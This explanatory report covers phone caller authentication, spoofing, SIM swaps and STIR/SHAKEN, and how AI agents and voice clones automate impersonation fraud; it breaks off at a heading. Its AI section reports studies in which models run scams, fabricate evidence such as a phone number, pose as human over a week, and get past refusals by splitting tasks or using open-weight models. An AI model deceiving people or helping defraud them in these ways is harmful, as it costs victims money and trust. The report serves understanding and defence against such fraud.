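# Telephone caller authentication and AI-automated impersonation

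## How does a phone network decide whose number to show, and why can it be faked?

Telephone caller authentication is the set of technical checks and rules that phone companies use to try to establish who is calling or texting. It exists because caller ID, the service that shows a number and sometimes a name before the recipient answers, displays what the calling side supplied. For most of caller ID's history, nobody along the way checked that information. Fraudsters take advantage of this for impersonation, which means pretending to be another person or organisation. Spoofing is a narrower term for showing a calling number or sender name that the caller or sender has no right to use, and plenty of impersonation is done without it.

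Americans reported losing $1.1 billion to phone fraud in 2025, according to US Federal Trade Commission figures cited in *Robocalls* (Altwlkany, Merćep and colleagues, 2026). The median loss was $1,835, compared with $1,000 for fraud that began with a text message. The paper gives several reasons why the problem keeps growing, including that calls cost very little, investigations have to cross borders, and AI now produces human-sounding speech in languages the fraudster does not speak.

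### The path of a call

Someone abroad can pose as a bank by calling a customer from a computer and making the customer's mobile show the number printed on the back of their bank card.

The originating provider, here an internet calling service, puts the call on the network. Intermediate providers carry it onward. Because this call crosses a border, one of them is also a gateway provider, which brings the call in from abroad. *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), from the US telecoms regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), defines a gateway provider as a US-based intermediate provider that receives a call directly from a foreign provider and hands it to another US provider. The terminating provider, here the customer's mobile carrier, makes the phone ring.

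Nobody plans this route from end to end. Adei, Madathil and colleagues (2025) explain in *Secure and Efficient Out-of-band Call Metadata Transmission* that each provider picks the next one by cost, reliability or its own policy, and they count more than 7,300 providers in the US alone. A provider's gateway typically ends the incoming session and starts a new one for the next leg, so that the provider can apply its own routing and billing. The number has therefore been copied more than once by the time it reaches the customer's screen.

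A phone call carries one or two caller numbers from the start. Under the *CLI Guidance* (2026) on calling line identification from Ofcom, the UK regulator, every call has a Network Number, which marks the point where it entered the public network. It may also have a Presentation Number, which the caller nominates and the recipient sees. On an ordinary call from a home line, the two are the same.

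The Network Number must be one that the originating provider holds, so it is fairly reliable for calls that start on a UK network. The reliability of the Presentation Number depends on who generates it. Sometimes the provider stores the number and adds it to each outgoing call, having checked once that the customer is entitled to it. With an office switchboard, the provider can check that the extension falls inside the range it assigned to that customer. But some calls join the public network far from where they began, and for these the customer's own equipment generates the number and the network cannot verify it. The provider relies on the customer's contractual promise to send only authentic numbers. Call centres that ring on behalf of several clients make a similar promise. In these cases, an impostor can break the promise and send a false number.

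Older signalling carries only the caller's number, and the recipient's provider looks up the matching name in one of several commercial databases, according to the FCC's *Rules and Regulations Implementing the Truth in Caller ID Act of 2009* (2011). A caller who fakes the bank's number can therefore make the bank's name appear on the customer's phone too. These databases were still the only widespread source of caller names when the FCC drafted its *Improving Verification and Presentation of Caller Identification Information* (2025), despite complaints that their entries are inaccurate and that some callers manipulate them.

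### Why later providers took the number on trust

Two types of technology carry phone calls, and neither originally had a way to authenticate the calling number. The older type uses circuit-switched lines, which hold a channel open for the length of the call. A system called Signaling System No. 7 (SS7) sends the control messages, including the calling number, on a channel separate from the voice. US carriers began to adopt SS7 in the early 1980s, which made caller ID possible. Engineers and regulators now call this older equipment non-IP because it does not use the Internet Protocol.

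Internet calling mostly uses the Session Initiation Protocol (SIP). A SIP call opens with a message called an INVITE, whose "From" field gives the caller's identity. From the beginning, users could write anything in that field. *Secure Telephone Identity Problem Statement and Requirements* (Peterson, Schulzrinne and Tschofenig, 2014), a paper for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets internet standards, compares it to the From line of an email. Providers added a second field, P-Asserted-Identity, that users cannot fill in themselves. It works within a group of companies that have agreed to trust one another, but it involves no cryptography, and a company receiving the call has no direct evidence of who wrote the entry. The paper says that in such a group "all trust is transitive", which means the assurance is only as good as the least trustworthy member.

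The problem persists when a call passes from an older network to a SIP network. The gateway between them writes a new INVITE, using whatever calling number it received. Peterson and his co-authors asked how the gateway could know that this number was authentic, and in 2014 there was no good answer.

Peterson and colleagues describe the original telephone network as having a limited number of carriers, all easy to identify and within reach of the law if they misbehaved. Under those conditions, a carrier could reasonably trust the caller's number that another carrier sent it. Internet calling removed those conditions by allowing companies that were not traditional carriers, and perhaps not even in the country whose numbers they were using, to offer voice service. The same company might be a customer in one call and a provider in the next. Faking a number had once taken special equipment or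 a fair amount of skill, but by 2011, the FCC found, shops were selling prepaid cards for it.

The terminating provider was badly placed to object because it usually had no relationship with the caller, and this is still true. Ofcom expects transit and terminating providers in the UK to check that a number has the right format, that it comes from an allocated range, and that it is not on a "do not originate" list of numbers that never make outgoing calls. It acknowledges that these providers cannot currently validate whether the number identifies the caller. The false bank call passes the first two checks because it shows the bank's real number. Providers can use the list to block the call only if the bank never makes outgoing calls from that number.

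The main attempt to prevent faked numbers is STIR/SHAKEN, a set of standards by which a provider digitally signs the calling number. It works only on internet-based (IP) networks, and a call loses its signature information when it passes through a non-IP segment, according to the FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2025).

### Sender names and SIM cards

A text message can show a name instead of a number. In many countries, a business that sends texts through a messaging company can choose a sender ID made of letters, such as "CBA" for an Australian bank, and the recipient's phone displays it at the top of the conversation. According to *Alphanumeric Sender IDs*, documentation from the messaging provider Twilio, recipients cannot reply to these IDs, and the US and Canada do not support them.

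Phones group all texts with the same sender ID into one thread, according to *Introduction (User guide for telcos)* by ACMA, the Australian communications regulator. A scam text sent under a bank's name therefore appears directly below the bank's real messages, and a customer who scrolls up to check finds a genuine history. The Australian Department of Infrastructure's *Fighting SMS impersonation scams* (2024) reproduces a scam text in a thread of legitimate messages. Some countries now keep registers of permitted names, and in Australia phone companies label unregistered names "Unverified", according to ACMA's *How the SMS Sender ID Register works* (2026).

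Mobile numbers can also be stolen. The carrier keeps a record that ties each number to a particular SIM, the card or built-in chip that identifies a subscriber to the network, and uses that record to route calls and texts. Staff and software have to be able to change the record because people lose and replace their phones. With the electronic SIMs in modern phones, carriers can do this without anyone handling a card. Davis Wright Tremaine (2023), a law firm, describes how an impostor calls customer service, poses as the subscriber and persuades the carrier to move the number to a device the impostor controls. This is called a SIM swap. In port-out fraud, the number also moves to a different carrier. US rules that the FCC (2023) adopted require a carrier to authenticate the customer before making either change.

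### Lawful reasons to show another number

Many honest calls display a number other than that of the line they come from, so banning the practice, the obvious remedy for faked numbers, would disrupt them. A doctor returning a patient's call from a private mobile may want the surgery's number to appear. A business shows its main line, where someone will pick up, instead of an outgoing line that nobody answers. A call centre working for a bank shows the bank's number because customers expect that number.

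The most serious case in the FCC's 2011 order concerns domestic violence shelters. Many phones refuse calls without caller ID, so a shelter cannot just withhold its number, but showing the real one might reveal to an abuser where a victim is staying. One example in the order is a call about custody that a court has ordered the victim to make.

Whether misleading caller ID is illegal in the US therefore depends on the caller's intent. The Truth in Caller ID Act, which became law in December 2010, makes it an offence to knowingly display misleading caller ID information with intent to defraud, cause harm or wrongfully obtain something of value. The FCC distinguishes permissible from impermissible spoofing, using the word more broadly than the definition above. Ofcom, the UK regulator, instead requires the caller to hold the number or have permission from whoever does. A shelter that displayed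 someone else's number without asking would probably not violate the US act but would break Ofcom's rule.

A provider can ask for a contract to check in advance that a caller has authority to use a number, but it can't see the caller's intent in the signalling. A call from a doctor showing the surgery's number and a call from a fraudster showing a bank's can look the same to every company that carries them. Peterson and colleagues observed that people who spoof numbers to commit fraud are already breaking other laws, so a total ban on spoofing would mainly affect callers like the doctor.

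### Three questions about one call

When a call shows the bank's number, the customer has to decide whether to believe the caller. That depends on whether the number is genuine, meaning that the caller has a right to show it, who is using it, and whether what they say is true.

The phone network can in principle determine whether a caller's number is genuine, because each number has a provider and a customer. It is harder to establish who is using the number. The best available evidence is the provider's record of its customer, which may contain little information and identifies an account, not the person speaking. The FCC acknowledges this limit in its summary of STIR/SHAKEN, saying the system can help reveal a spoofed number, "but it does not let them know who is calling". Telephone records also can't show whether the caller's claims are true, such as a claim that the customer's savings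 are in danger and must be moved to a "safe account".

The answers vary independently, and how a call looks can be misleading. Suppose the bank's real fraud team hires a call centre that rings from a number the customer has never seen. The number is genuine, the caller has the bank's authority and the warning is true, yet the call looks far more suspicious than the impostor's.

Altwlkany and colleagues distinguish between faking a number, faking a voice (such as using AI to clone a relative's) and voice phishing, which is tricking someone by phone into giving up money or information. Voice phishing may involve a faked number or voice, but doesn't have to.

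### Four routes to the same lie

An impostor posing as a bank can falsify the number or the sender name. The IETF's *Secure Telephone Identity Threat Model* treats the ability to impersonate a calling number as the main enabler of voice phishing and of robocalling, which means calling people with an automatic dialler or a recorded or artificial voice. A false number can also fool automated systems that accept the calling number as a security check. Certain voicemail systems, for instance, have played messages without a password to any call that appeared to come from the owner's phone. Faking a number does not require breaking into a phone company. In the threat model of *CallShield* (2026), a proposal for authenticating callers through the audio itself, the attacker poses as a bank by combining a false caller ID with deceptive audio, and the model explicitly excludes compromised carriers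 and colluding insiders.

Renting a number is less conspicuous than spoofing one. The impostor pays a provider for an ordinary number, then says "I'm calling from your bank". Because the impostor is entitled to display that number, a check for spoofing finds nothing wrong. Calling back, a common precaution, reaches the real bank if the number was spoofed but the impostor if it was rented. Peterson and colleagues warned in 2014 that callers can keep switching identities if numbers are cheap and the companies handing them out cannot or will not establish who is asking. The defence has to come from providers vetting their customers, which the FCC requires of originating providers under the name "know your customer".

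An impostor can also steal a number from its owner, through the SIM swap or port-out fraud described above. Lee, Kaiser and colleagues, in *An Empirical Study of Wireless Carrier Authentication for SIM Swaps*, examined the checks meant to prevent this at five prepaid carriers. The impostor often uses the stolen number to pose as the customer to the bank, rather than as the bank to the customer, and receives the calls and one-time codes that the bank sends to it. The number is genuine and registered to a real account holder, but someone else is using it.

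Finally, an impostor can bypass the carriers by using an internet messaging app. Ofcom's rules on caller ID cover services that connect to numbers in a national or international numbering plan, and a call between two accounts inside an app does not have to use such a number. Fraudsters often use the phone network only to make first contact. Japan recorded ¥141.42 billion (about $900 million) in losses to telephone fraud in 2025, and Altwlkany and colleagues report that the typical victim there first received an international phone call and then moved, at the fraudster's direction, to a video chat on the messaging app Line. A carrier might have flagged or blocked the first call, but it had no part in the video chat.

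## What can AI agents now do in an impersonation campaign?

An impostor can fake, rent or steal the number that appears on the victim's screen, but someone then has to hold the conversation. The cost of that labour has always limited fraud. In *I Do Intend to Deliver*, a study of whether current AI models will run a scam, Squire (2026) observes that a scam earning a few dollars per victim is profitable only with many victims, and that reaching them has meant hiring people to talk.

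An impostor has to choose targets, gather personal details about them, write an opening, talk or text live, adapt to the replies and follow up with people who hesitate. *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025) divides this work into four stages and argues that language models can automate all of them. Experiments mostly support this, though they usually test only one or two stages at a time. In observed crime, AI mainly assists human workers, and there is little evidence of fully automated campaigns.

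The two tools that matter most for phone calls are AI calling agents and voice clones. An AI calling agent is software that holds a live phone conversation. It transcribes the victim's speech, composes a reply with a language model, and speaks the reply in a synthetic voice. A voice clone is a synthetic voice made from a recording to sound like a particular person. *The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* (2025) explains that one part of a cloning system reduces the recording to a compact representation of the voice, and another applies this to new text or to someone else's speech. A human fraudster can therefore talk through a clone. A calling agent can also use a stock voice. An impostor posing as the bank's fraud team doesn't need a clone, because the customer has never heard the real employee.

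### Finding people and writing to them

Spear phishing means sending a fraudulent message written for a particular recipient. It used to take time because someone had to research the target and write a convincing message. Heiding and colleagues (2024) automated both steps in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*. Their software found accurate and useful information about the target in 88% of cases. Its emails had a click rate of 54%, the same as emails written by human experts, compared with 12% for ordinary scam emails. Adding a human to the process raised the rate to only 56%.

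So AI could already match skilled people at this kind of writing in 2024, and later research has tested other settings. *Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents* (2026) cites a study of 9,000 people at a large university, which found that AI-written emails that appeared to come from inside the organisation worked as well as those by communications professionals. *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (2025) describes a trial in which 108 older volunteers, who had agreed to join a study about email, were each sent one to three AI-written emails, and some clicked.

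Automated research finds phone numbers less reliably than email addresses. The survey *LLM agents security duality* (2026) describes a group of cooperating AI agents that collected email addresses with 95.9% accuracy but phone numbers with only 71.4%. That may not hold an impostor back much, since calling a wrong number wastes little time or money. Impostors can also draw on leaked records. One participant in *Essential, Yet Overlooked* (2026), an interview study of blind and low-vision people, described an attack on her boyfriend that used details from data breaches and coordinated calls with texts to get money through Apple Pay.

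### Holding the conversation

Researchers had also built working AI callers by 2024. According to Squire, Fang and colleagues made voice agents that carried out common phone scams from start to finish. Figueiredo and colleagues built ViKing, which connects a language model to speech synthesis and telephone equipment. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) reports that ViKing obtained sensitive information from people "at substantial rates" in controlled experiments. The hacking conference DEF CON now regularly holds an AI version of its phone-deception contest.

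More recent trials have tested whether an AI agent can sustain a deception for days. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan et al., 2025) examines romance-baiting, in which fraudsters spend weeks or months building an emotional bond before proposing a fake investment. The researchers told volunteers they would chat on WhatsApp with two people for a week, spending at least 15 minutes a day with each. One partner was a trained human and the other an AI agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The agent kept summaries of earlier days, delayed its replies, made small typing errors and restarted the conversation after long silences.

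On the seventh day, the AI agent and the human partners each asked volunteers to install a harmless app. The agent persuaded 46% of volunteers, while the human partners persuaded 18%. Volunteers also gave the agent higher trust scores and sent it between 70% and 80% of their messages.

Only 22 people completed the trial, so these percentages represent about ten people and about four people. The two partners recommended different apps and gave different reasons. The human partners had six hours of training, whereas workers in real scam operations have months of practice and may face violence if they miss their quotas. The trial is therefore little help in judging how AI would compare with professional fraudsters. It is better evidence that an AI agent can pass as human for a week, and the agent tested used two models that are now old.

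In November 2026, Squire tested whether ten newer models would run a scam. Each model played someone giving away patio furniture who wanted a delivery fee in advance. The instructions did not contain the word "scam". The test had no human subjects. The same model also played the buyer, with one of four personalities that ranged from credulous to guarded. The buyer paid in 737 of the 1,200 conversations (61%), usually by the third turn.

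The guarded buyer wanted evidence that the seller was a real person who could be found. When the model agreed to play the seller, this buyer paid in 21% of conversations, compared with 87% to 92% for the other three buyers. But some sellers made up the evidence. The Chinese model Kimi K3 invented a phone number in 16 conversations with the guarded buyer, who paid every time. The number reassured the buyer even though the simulation did not allow calls.

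These payment rates don't predict how often people would pay, because the buyers were AI models instructed to want the furniture and to pay once certain conditions were met. The experiment does show how easy it has become to set up the seller's side. An earlier study cited in *Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents* used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to write messages for 600 members of the British Parliament, and needed specially worded prompts to get around the models' safety training. Squire used plain instructions, and eight of the ten models played the seller in almost every conversation.

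### Whether listeners can tell

*People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2024) found that commercial tools could use a few seconds of audio to clone a voice well enough to fool people much of the time, according to *The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust*. Farid has a commercial interest in the problem because he co-founded a company that develops detection technology, but other research supports the same conclusion.

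Bhatti and colleagues tested whether listeners could tell AI voices from human ones in scam calls. They wrote four 10- to 15-second openings for fraudulent calls about subjects such as a bank account or a lottery prize. Two American men recorded the scripts, and a commercial speech service produced versions in two stock voices. All versions had the same "ums" and pauses. The 22 listeners heard 16 clips, half of them AI-generated, and identified 37.5% correctly, which is worse than guessing. Most listeners took six of the eight AI clips for human and five of the eight human clips for AI.

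Listeners were 37.5% accurate, which seems at odds with the paper's conclusion that they had almost no ability to tell human and AI clips apart. With equal numbers of each, that figure means listeners labeled human clips "AI" more often than they did AI clips, by 25 percentage points. They may have heard a real difference and interpreted it backwards. An amateur reading scripted hesitations could easily sound less natural than software tuned for the purpose. The result might also depend on the particular voices used, since there were only two human speakers and two synthetic voices.

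The study used stock voices, so it doesn't show whether a mother could tell a clone of her son's voice from the real one. Listeners were often moderately or highly confident when they were wrong, so a victim's belief about whether the caller was AI is poor evidence for fraud statistics.

### AI in observed fraud

The best evidence comes from Gressel and colleagues' interviews with 145 insiders from romance-baiting operations, mostly trafficking survivors who had worked in guarded compounds in Southeast Asia. The researchers began asking about AI in late 2024, and all 34 people they interviewed from then on said they had used ChatGPT in their daily work. They used it to polish and translate messages and to draft replies based on the chat history. Workers also routinely used face-swapping software in short video calls to convince victims that the false identity was real.

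Less common uses included generating a new version of the opening message for each recipient and having one worker run several AI-drafted chats at once. No insider reported that AI ran the whole trust-building stage. Senior staff still took over to get the money, because operators considered that part too valuable to risk. That left plenty to automate, since 87% of the staff in one division of about 300 people did the scripted work of making contact and building trust.

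This evidence concerns text-based fraud. Cases involving impersonated voices and faces are more recent, and the evidence that AI was involved varies:

- **FBI officials.** The FBI has warned of AI-generated videos of its senior officials that direct people to fake copies of its complaints website, according to SC Media's *FBI warns of scammers impersonating agency online* (2026). This is one of the better-supported claims, because investigators can examine a video and the FBI knows what its officials have recorded.
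- **Executives and lawyers.** In November 2026, US prosecutors announced charges against three people who allegedly used AI to impersonate company executives and lawyers and stole about $129 million. The indictment describes thousands of targets over more than a year and a half, including hospital systems and a bank, according to CBS News' *3 allegedly used AI to steal some $129 million from companies*. The defendants were awaiting extradition after their arrest in Europe, as ABC News reported in *Trio used AI to impersonate corporate execs* (2026). These are allegations, not findings by a court.
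- **A sheriff and election candidates.** Police say that scammers cloned the voice of a particular sheriff, Cole (2026) reports in *Police Say Scammers Used AI to Clone a Sheriff's Voice*. An FBI warning before the 2026 midterm elections concerned cloned voices of candidates, according to Markovic (2026), in *Scammers clone candidates' voices to steal cash and voter data*. Both claims rest on the word of the authorities, and a good human mimic might sound much the same to a victim.
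- **Relatives.** A participant in *Essential, Yet Overlooked* said that callers had used AI voices to fake family emergencies, and that a neighbour had lost $15,000. This is a second-hand account, so AI use here is only a suspicion. The participant's family now uses code words to check that a distress call is real.

None of these cases establishes that an AI calling agent held the conversation. A person can speak through a cloned voice or play a prepared recording, and the victim would have trouble telling the difference.

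### What the loss figures can and cannot isolate

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2026) received more than a million reports of impostor scams in 2025. Reported losses rose nearly 20% to $3.5 billion. Reports of government impostors rose 40%, partly because of fake texts about unpaid road tolls. About four in five people who reported an impostor scam lost nothing, and the median loss among the rest was $700, according to Quartz (2026). Business impostors took nearly $1 billion, with fake banks taking the largest share, and government impostors took about $920 million.

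The FBI collects complaints separately through its Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3). Its *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) lists 32,424 complaints of government impersonation and losses of $797.9 million. A more recent FBI notice, *Scammers Impersonating Law Enforcement and Government Officials in Fraud Schemes* (2026), lists nearly 61,000 complaints and more than $1.6 billion in losses from January 2025 to July 2026. If the two documents count the same things, about 28,500 of those complaints came in the first seven months of 2026, and the monthly average rose from about 2,700 in 2025 to about 4,100. Most of these scams begin with an unsolicited phone call, and the callers often spoof an agency's real number.

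These totals don't separate out the fraud that involved AI. The FBI introduced an "AI related" label in the 2025 report and applied it to 22,364 complaints with losses of $893.3 million, about 4% of all the losses reported to IC3. But the label covers much more than impersonation by phone. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) attributes about 4,400 of the complaints and $632 million of the losses to investment fraud, which leaves about $261 million for every other kind of fraud. According to AARP, an organisation for older Americans, the total does include calls in which scammers use cloned voices to pose as relatives in distress.

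The FBI acknowledges that its AI figures may be too low, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. SecureWorld's *FBI: AI-Enabled Fraud Topped $893M in 2025* (2026) calls the total "a floor, not a ceiling". The total is probably an undercount, because it only includes complaints that mention AI, and many victims won't have noticed it. But $893 million isn't a strict minimum. Some people will have mistaken a human caller for AI, as the listeners in Bhatti's study did, and a complaint about a bogus "AI trading" platform could mention AI even if the fraudsters never used it.

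Under-reporting affects all these figures. *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (2026) cites an FTC estimate that all types of fraud may have cost US consumers as much as $195.9 billion in 2024. That is more than nine times the losses reported to IC3 in 2025.

### The cost of 10,000 tailored calls

Suppose an impostor wants to hold 10,000 phone conversations, each tailored to a particular person. A human caller might spend five minutes researching each person and four minutes talking, which adds up to 1,500 hours. Assume callers cost $3 an hour and a phone line costs 1 cent a minute.

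Squire provides a measured price for the AI agent. The 1,200 text conversations cost at most $18, or 1.5 cents each, covering both the buyer and the seller. The calculation below allows 1.5 cents for researching each target and 1.5 cents for the conversation, and assumes that speech recognition and a synthetic voice cost 5 cents a minute.

| Cost of 10,000 conversations | Human callers | AI agents |
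|---|---:|---:|
| Research | $2,500 | $150 |
| Conversation | $2,000 | $150 |
| Speech recognition and synthetic voice | $0 | $2,000 |
| Phone line | $400 | $400 |
| **Total** | **$4,900** | **$2,700** |

All of these prices except the 1.5 cents are assumptions, and the result depends heavily on them. If callers cost $15 an hour, the human total rises to $22,900, more than eight times the cost of the AI agents. If callers cost less than about $1.50 an hour, they are cheaper than AI. This is consistent with insiders telling Gressel and colleagues that trafficked labour still cost less than access to AI models. Most of the AI cost in this example is for the voice, so a text campaign would cost only $300 plus the cost of sending the messages.

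AI's speed advantage is larger and depends less on the assumed prices. One person working 40 hours a week would need about 37 weeks to do the research and make the calls. An AI system running 84 calls at once could complete all 40,000 minutes of conversation in an eight-hour day. It also wouldn't need a compound full of workers that police could raid.

### Why refusals by hosted models do not limit the threat

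Companies that host AI models on their own servers train them to refuse harmful requests, and this sometimes works. In Squire's experiment, Grok 4.7 refused all 120 times. Claude Opus 5.5 rarely refused, but in 88 of its 120 conversations it agreed that the buyer could pay on delivery, which removed the danger. OpenAI's GPT-6.1, however, obtained advance payment in 90 conversations, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so in 78. In 65 of those 78, Sonnet obtained the payment even though it had recognised the possible scam in its reasoning.

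An impostor can get around better refusals by using an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. The developer can't see how such a model is being used or close the user's account, and the user can retrain it to remove refusals. Squire found little or no safety behaviour in Qwen, GLM, Nemotron, DeepSeek and Kimi, all from open-weight families. When Kimi played the seller, it obtained payment in 93% of conversations, the highest rate of the ten models. An impostor whose request Grok refused could switch to a very capable model that refuses less often.

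Much of the work in a scam also looks harmless in isolation. A model has no obvious reason to refuse to translate a friendly message or ask how someone's day went. Gressel and colleagues ran romance-baiting conversations through three widely used content filters, and the filters flagged none of them. The researchers also found that a single sentence of instructions made hosted models deny being AI. According to Squire, Badhe's ScamAgent avoided refusals by splitting a scam call into innocent-looking tasks. Some models comply even when a prompt explicitly states a malicious purpose. In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Meta AI wrote a phishing email in response to such a prompt.

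### What changes for the phone network

An impostor no longer needs to hire more people to make more calls. In the cost example, one worker would need most of a year to make all the calls, while AI agents making 84 calls at a time would need a day. The supply of phone lines and numbers is now the main limit on a campaign's size, so the companies that provide them have more influence over it.

An AI agent can also say something different on each call, whereas a traditional robocall campaign plays everyone the same recording. In texts, it can generate a new greeting for each recipient, which makes it harder for a filter to spot repeated wording. Gressel's insiders already used ChatGPT to write to victims in Arabic, Cantonese, Spanish, Portuguese, French and Italian, so speaking a language that few fraudsters know is no longer reliable protection.

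An AI agent can also keep pursuing a target at little cost. It can remember what the target said, wait several days and try again, perhaps by text after an unsuccessful call. A carrier may not recognize that these contacts are related, especially if they come from different numbers.

Tailoring also makes it practical to place fewer calls from each number. Recorded robocalls must reach huge numbers of people because so few respond. If tailored conversations succeed more often, an impostor can spread the calls across more numbers. At ten calls per number, the 10,000 calls in the example would require 1,000 numbers, and each number's traffic could resemble an ordinary subscriber's. This is an inference from the economics rather than a pattern measured in network traffic, and the price of numbers would affect how thinly an impostor could spread the calls.

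If providers can verify that a caller has the right to use the number on the screen, they can catch a spoofed number whether a person or an AI agent is speaking. But if the impostor has rented the number, the check will pass either way.

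## How does STIR/SHAKEN work, and what does a signature prove?

US providers use STIR/SHAKEN to check whether a caller has the right to show a number. STIR (Secure Telephone Identity Revisited) is a set of protocols from an IETF working group. SHAKEN (Signature-based Handling of Asserted information using toKENs) is a specification for how phone companies apply them. It comes from the Alliance for Telecommunications Industry Solutions (ATIS), a standards body, and the SIP Forum, an industry association.

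The originating provider signs a short statement about the calling number, and the terminating provider checks the signature. If the check succeeds, the terminating provider knows which company signed the statement and that nobody altered it on the way. It no longer has to rely on every company along the route to pass on the number honestly.

### One signed call

Suppose a bank employee calls a customer from a desk phone, using a number that the phone company assigned to the bank. That company is the originating provider.

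The provider first establishes which of its customers is calling. A mobile carrier can use the secret keys on the SIM card, and an internet calling service can use a password. With an office switchboard, the provider may recognise the network address or the physical line. The provider then checks whether the customer is allowed to display the number. According to ATIS's 2020 technical report *A Framework for SHAKEN Attestation and Origination Identifier*, this is largely administrative work that the provider does before any call, for instance by listing the customer's numbers in a database. The provider records what it knows as an attestation of A, B or C.

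Next, the provider builds a PASSporT (Personal Assertion Token), a short block of text containing the calling number, the called number, the time, the attestation and a code for the origin of the call. Either the provider or the customer's equipment supplies the calling number. If the customer's equipment supplies it, the provider should give the call an A attestation only if it has established that the customer may use that number.

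The provider then signs the token with its private key, a secret number that only it or a company acting for it should hold. *PASSporT* (Wendt and Peterson, 2018) requires all implementations to support a signing method called ES256. The software reduces the token's text to a 256-bit fingerprint and combines this with the private key to produce the signature. If someone changes even one digit of the calling number, the fingerprint changes and the signature no longer matches. Anyone with the corresponding public key can detect this, but they can't use that key to sign anything.

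The provider places the signed token in the Identity header, a field of the SIP INVITE message that sets up the call. Intermediate providers are supposed to pass the token on unchanged.

When the call arrives, the terminating provider fetches the signer's certificate from a web address in the token. The certificate links the public key to a particular phone company. The terminating provider confirms that an approved organisation issued the certificate, then uses the public key to check the signature. It also compares the two phone numbers and the time in the token with those of the call.

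These comparisons stop a fraudster from copying a genuine token into a false call. A token from the bank's call to one customer contains that customer's number, so it fails if the fraudster calls anyone else. The timestamp stops the fraudster from reusing it on the same customer the next day. *Personal Assertion Token (PaSSporT) Extension for Signature-based Handling of Asserted information* (Wendt and Barnes, 2019) explains that the terminating provider can't check the attestation or the origin code this way. The provider can confirm that a particular company wrote "A", but it has to trust that company that the A is correct.

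The verification result goes to software that ATIS calls "call validation treatment", which the terminating provider or an outside company may run. This software can combine the result with other evidence about the call and decide what the handset should display, so the result doesn't by itself determine what happens to the call.

A missing signature is harder to interpret than an invalid one. *SIP Identity* (Peterson, 2018), the standard for the Identity header, lists malicious removal of the header among its security considerations. If a company along the route deletes the header, the call looks the same as one that nobody signed. Legitimate calls also lose their signatures when they cross older equipment, so the terminating provider can't assume that an unsigned call is fraudulent.

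### What the token contains

The main part of a PASSporT for the bank's call might look like this, with invented numbers:

```
{
  "attest": "A",
  "dest": {"tn": ["12025550143"]},
  "iat": 1796137200,
  "orig": {"tn": "12025550108"},
  "origid": "7c1f0e52-3b9a-4d6e-9a41-5f20c8d7b613"
}
```

- `attest` is the attestation.
- `dest` is the destination, here the customer's telephone number ("tn"). A token can list more than one.
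- `iat` means "issued at". It gives the time as the number of seconds since the start of 1970, which in this case works out to 3 p.m. UTC on December 1, 2026.
- `orig` is the calling number. A token must have exactly one.
- `origid` is the origin identifier, a code that the provider chooses to represent the source of the call within its own network. The source might be a customer, a gateway or a whole region, and other companies can't tell which from the code.

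A short header before this text identifies it as a SHAKEN token, names the signing method and gives the certificate's address.

The token has no field for the caller's name or account. ATIS notes that the calling number is the only customer identity the token conveys, and that a number may not identify one customer uniquely. The certificate identifies the phone company that signed the token.

The standards documents disagree about how to use the origin identifier. Wendt and Barnes recommend a new code for every call, generated so that only the provider can tell which calls share a source. This protects callers' privacy. ATIS recommends a lasting code, so that terminating providers can recognise calls from the same source even when the numbers differ. ATIS acknowledges that a permanent code for a household could reveal private information when combined with calling patterns.

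The token is signed but not encrypted, so anyone who obtains it can read it. Before sending it, the provider encodes it as a string of letters and digits that looks scrambled, but reversing the encoding doesn't require a key. The signature makes any changes to the token detectable. The FCC's May 2026 proposal to tighten the system is therefore misleading when it describes providers as "encrypting" information into the PASSporT and the terminating provider as using the public key to "decrypt" it.

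This matters little while the token travels only with the call, because the companies on the route already see both numbers, but more if copies go elsewhere. Adei and colleagues criticise a scheme for older networks that would store tokens in outside databases, in part because a signed record of who called whom is more convincing evidence and so more damaging if it leaks.

### What A, B and C mean

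The SHAKEN standard sets these conditions for the provider that signs:

- A, or full attestation: the provider is responsible for putting the call onto the IP voice network. It has a "direct authenticated relationship" with its customer and knows who that customer is. It has also established a "verified association" between the customer and the calling number.
- B, or partial attestation: the provider is responsible for originating the call and has the same kind of relationship with the customer, but has not established a verified association with the number.
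- C, or gateway attestation: the provider has no relationship with whoever initiated the call. The usual example is an international gateway.

Sources differ on whether an originating provider may give a call a C. According to the FCC, the standards also permit a C when a provider cannot meet the conditions for A or B, and ATIS suggests it for a customer whose real-world identity the provider hasn't sufficiently determined. But the industry board that governs STIR/SHAKEN lists a C from an originating provider as an example of improper attestation in its guidance. A terminating provider that receives a C therefore can't be sure whether the call came from outside the system or from a provider that doesn't know its own customer.

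The larger problem is the meaning of "verified association". Wendt and Barnes say the term typically refers to a link between a customer and a device, such as a subscriber account and its SIM card, whereas the attestation criteria concern a link between a customer and a number. The SHAKEN standard lets each provider decide what gives a customer a legitimate right to a number, warning only that the provider's reputation may depend on how rigorous it is.

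ATIS describes several methods that a provider might use to establish that a customer is authorised to use a number, and they vary greatly in strength. If the provider assigned the number, it can consult its own records. If another company assigned it, the provider may accept a letter of authorisation from that company. It may send a code to the number by call or text and ask the customer to repeat it. Or it may check no numbers at all and rely on a contract in which the customer promises to use only authorised ones.

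Lingo Telecom relied on this kind of promise when it gave A attestations to 3,978 spoofed calls carrying an AI-generated imitation of President Joe Biden's voice. In May 2026, the FCC proposed that a general promise should not be enough for an A attestation. It also asked whether to accept an agreement that lists the specific numbers a customer will use.

### Who may sign

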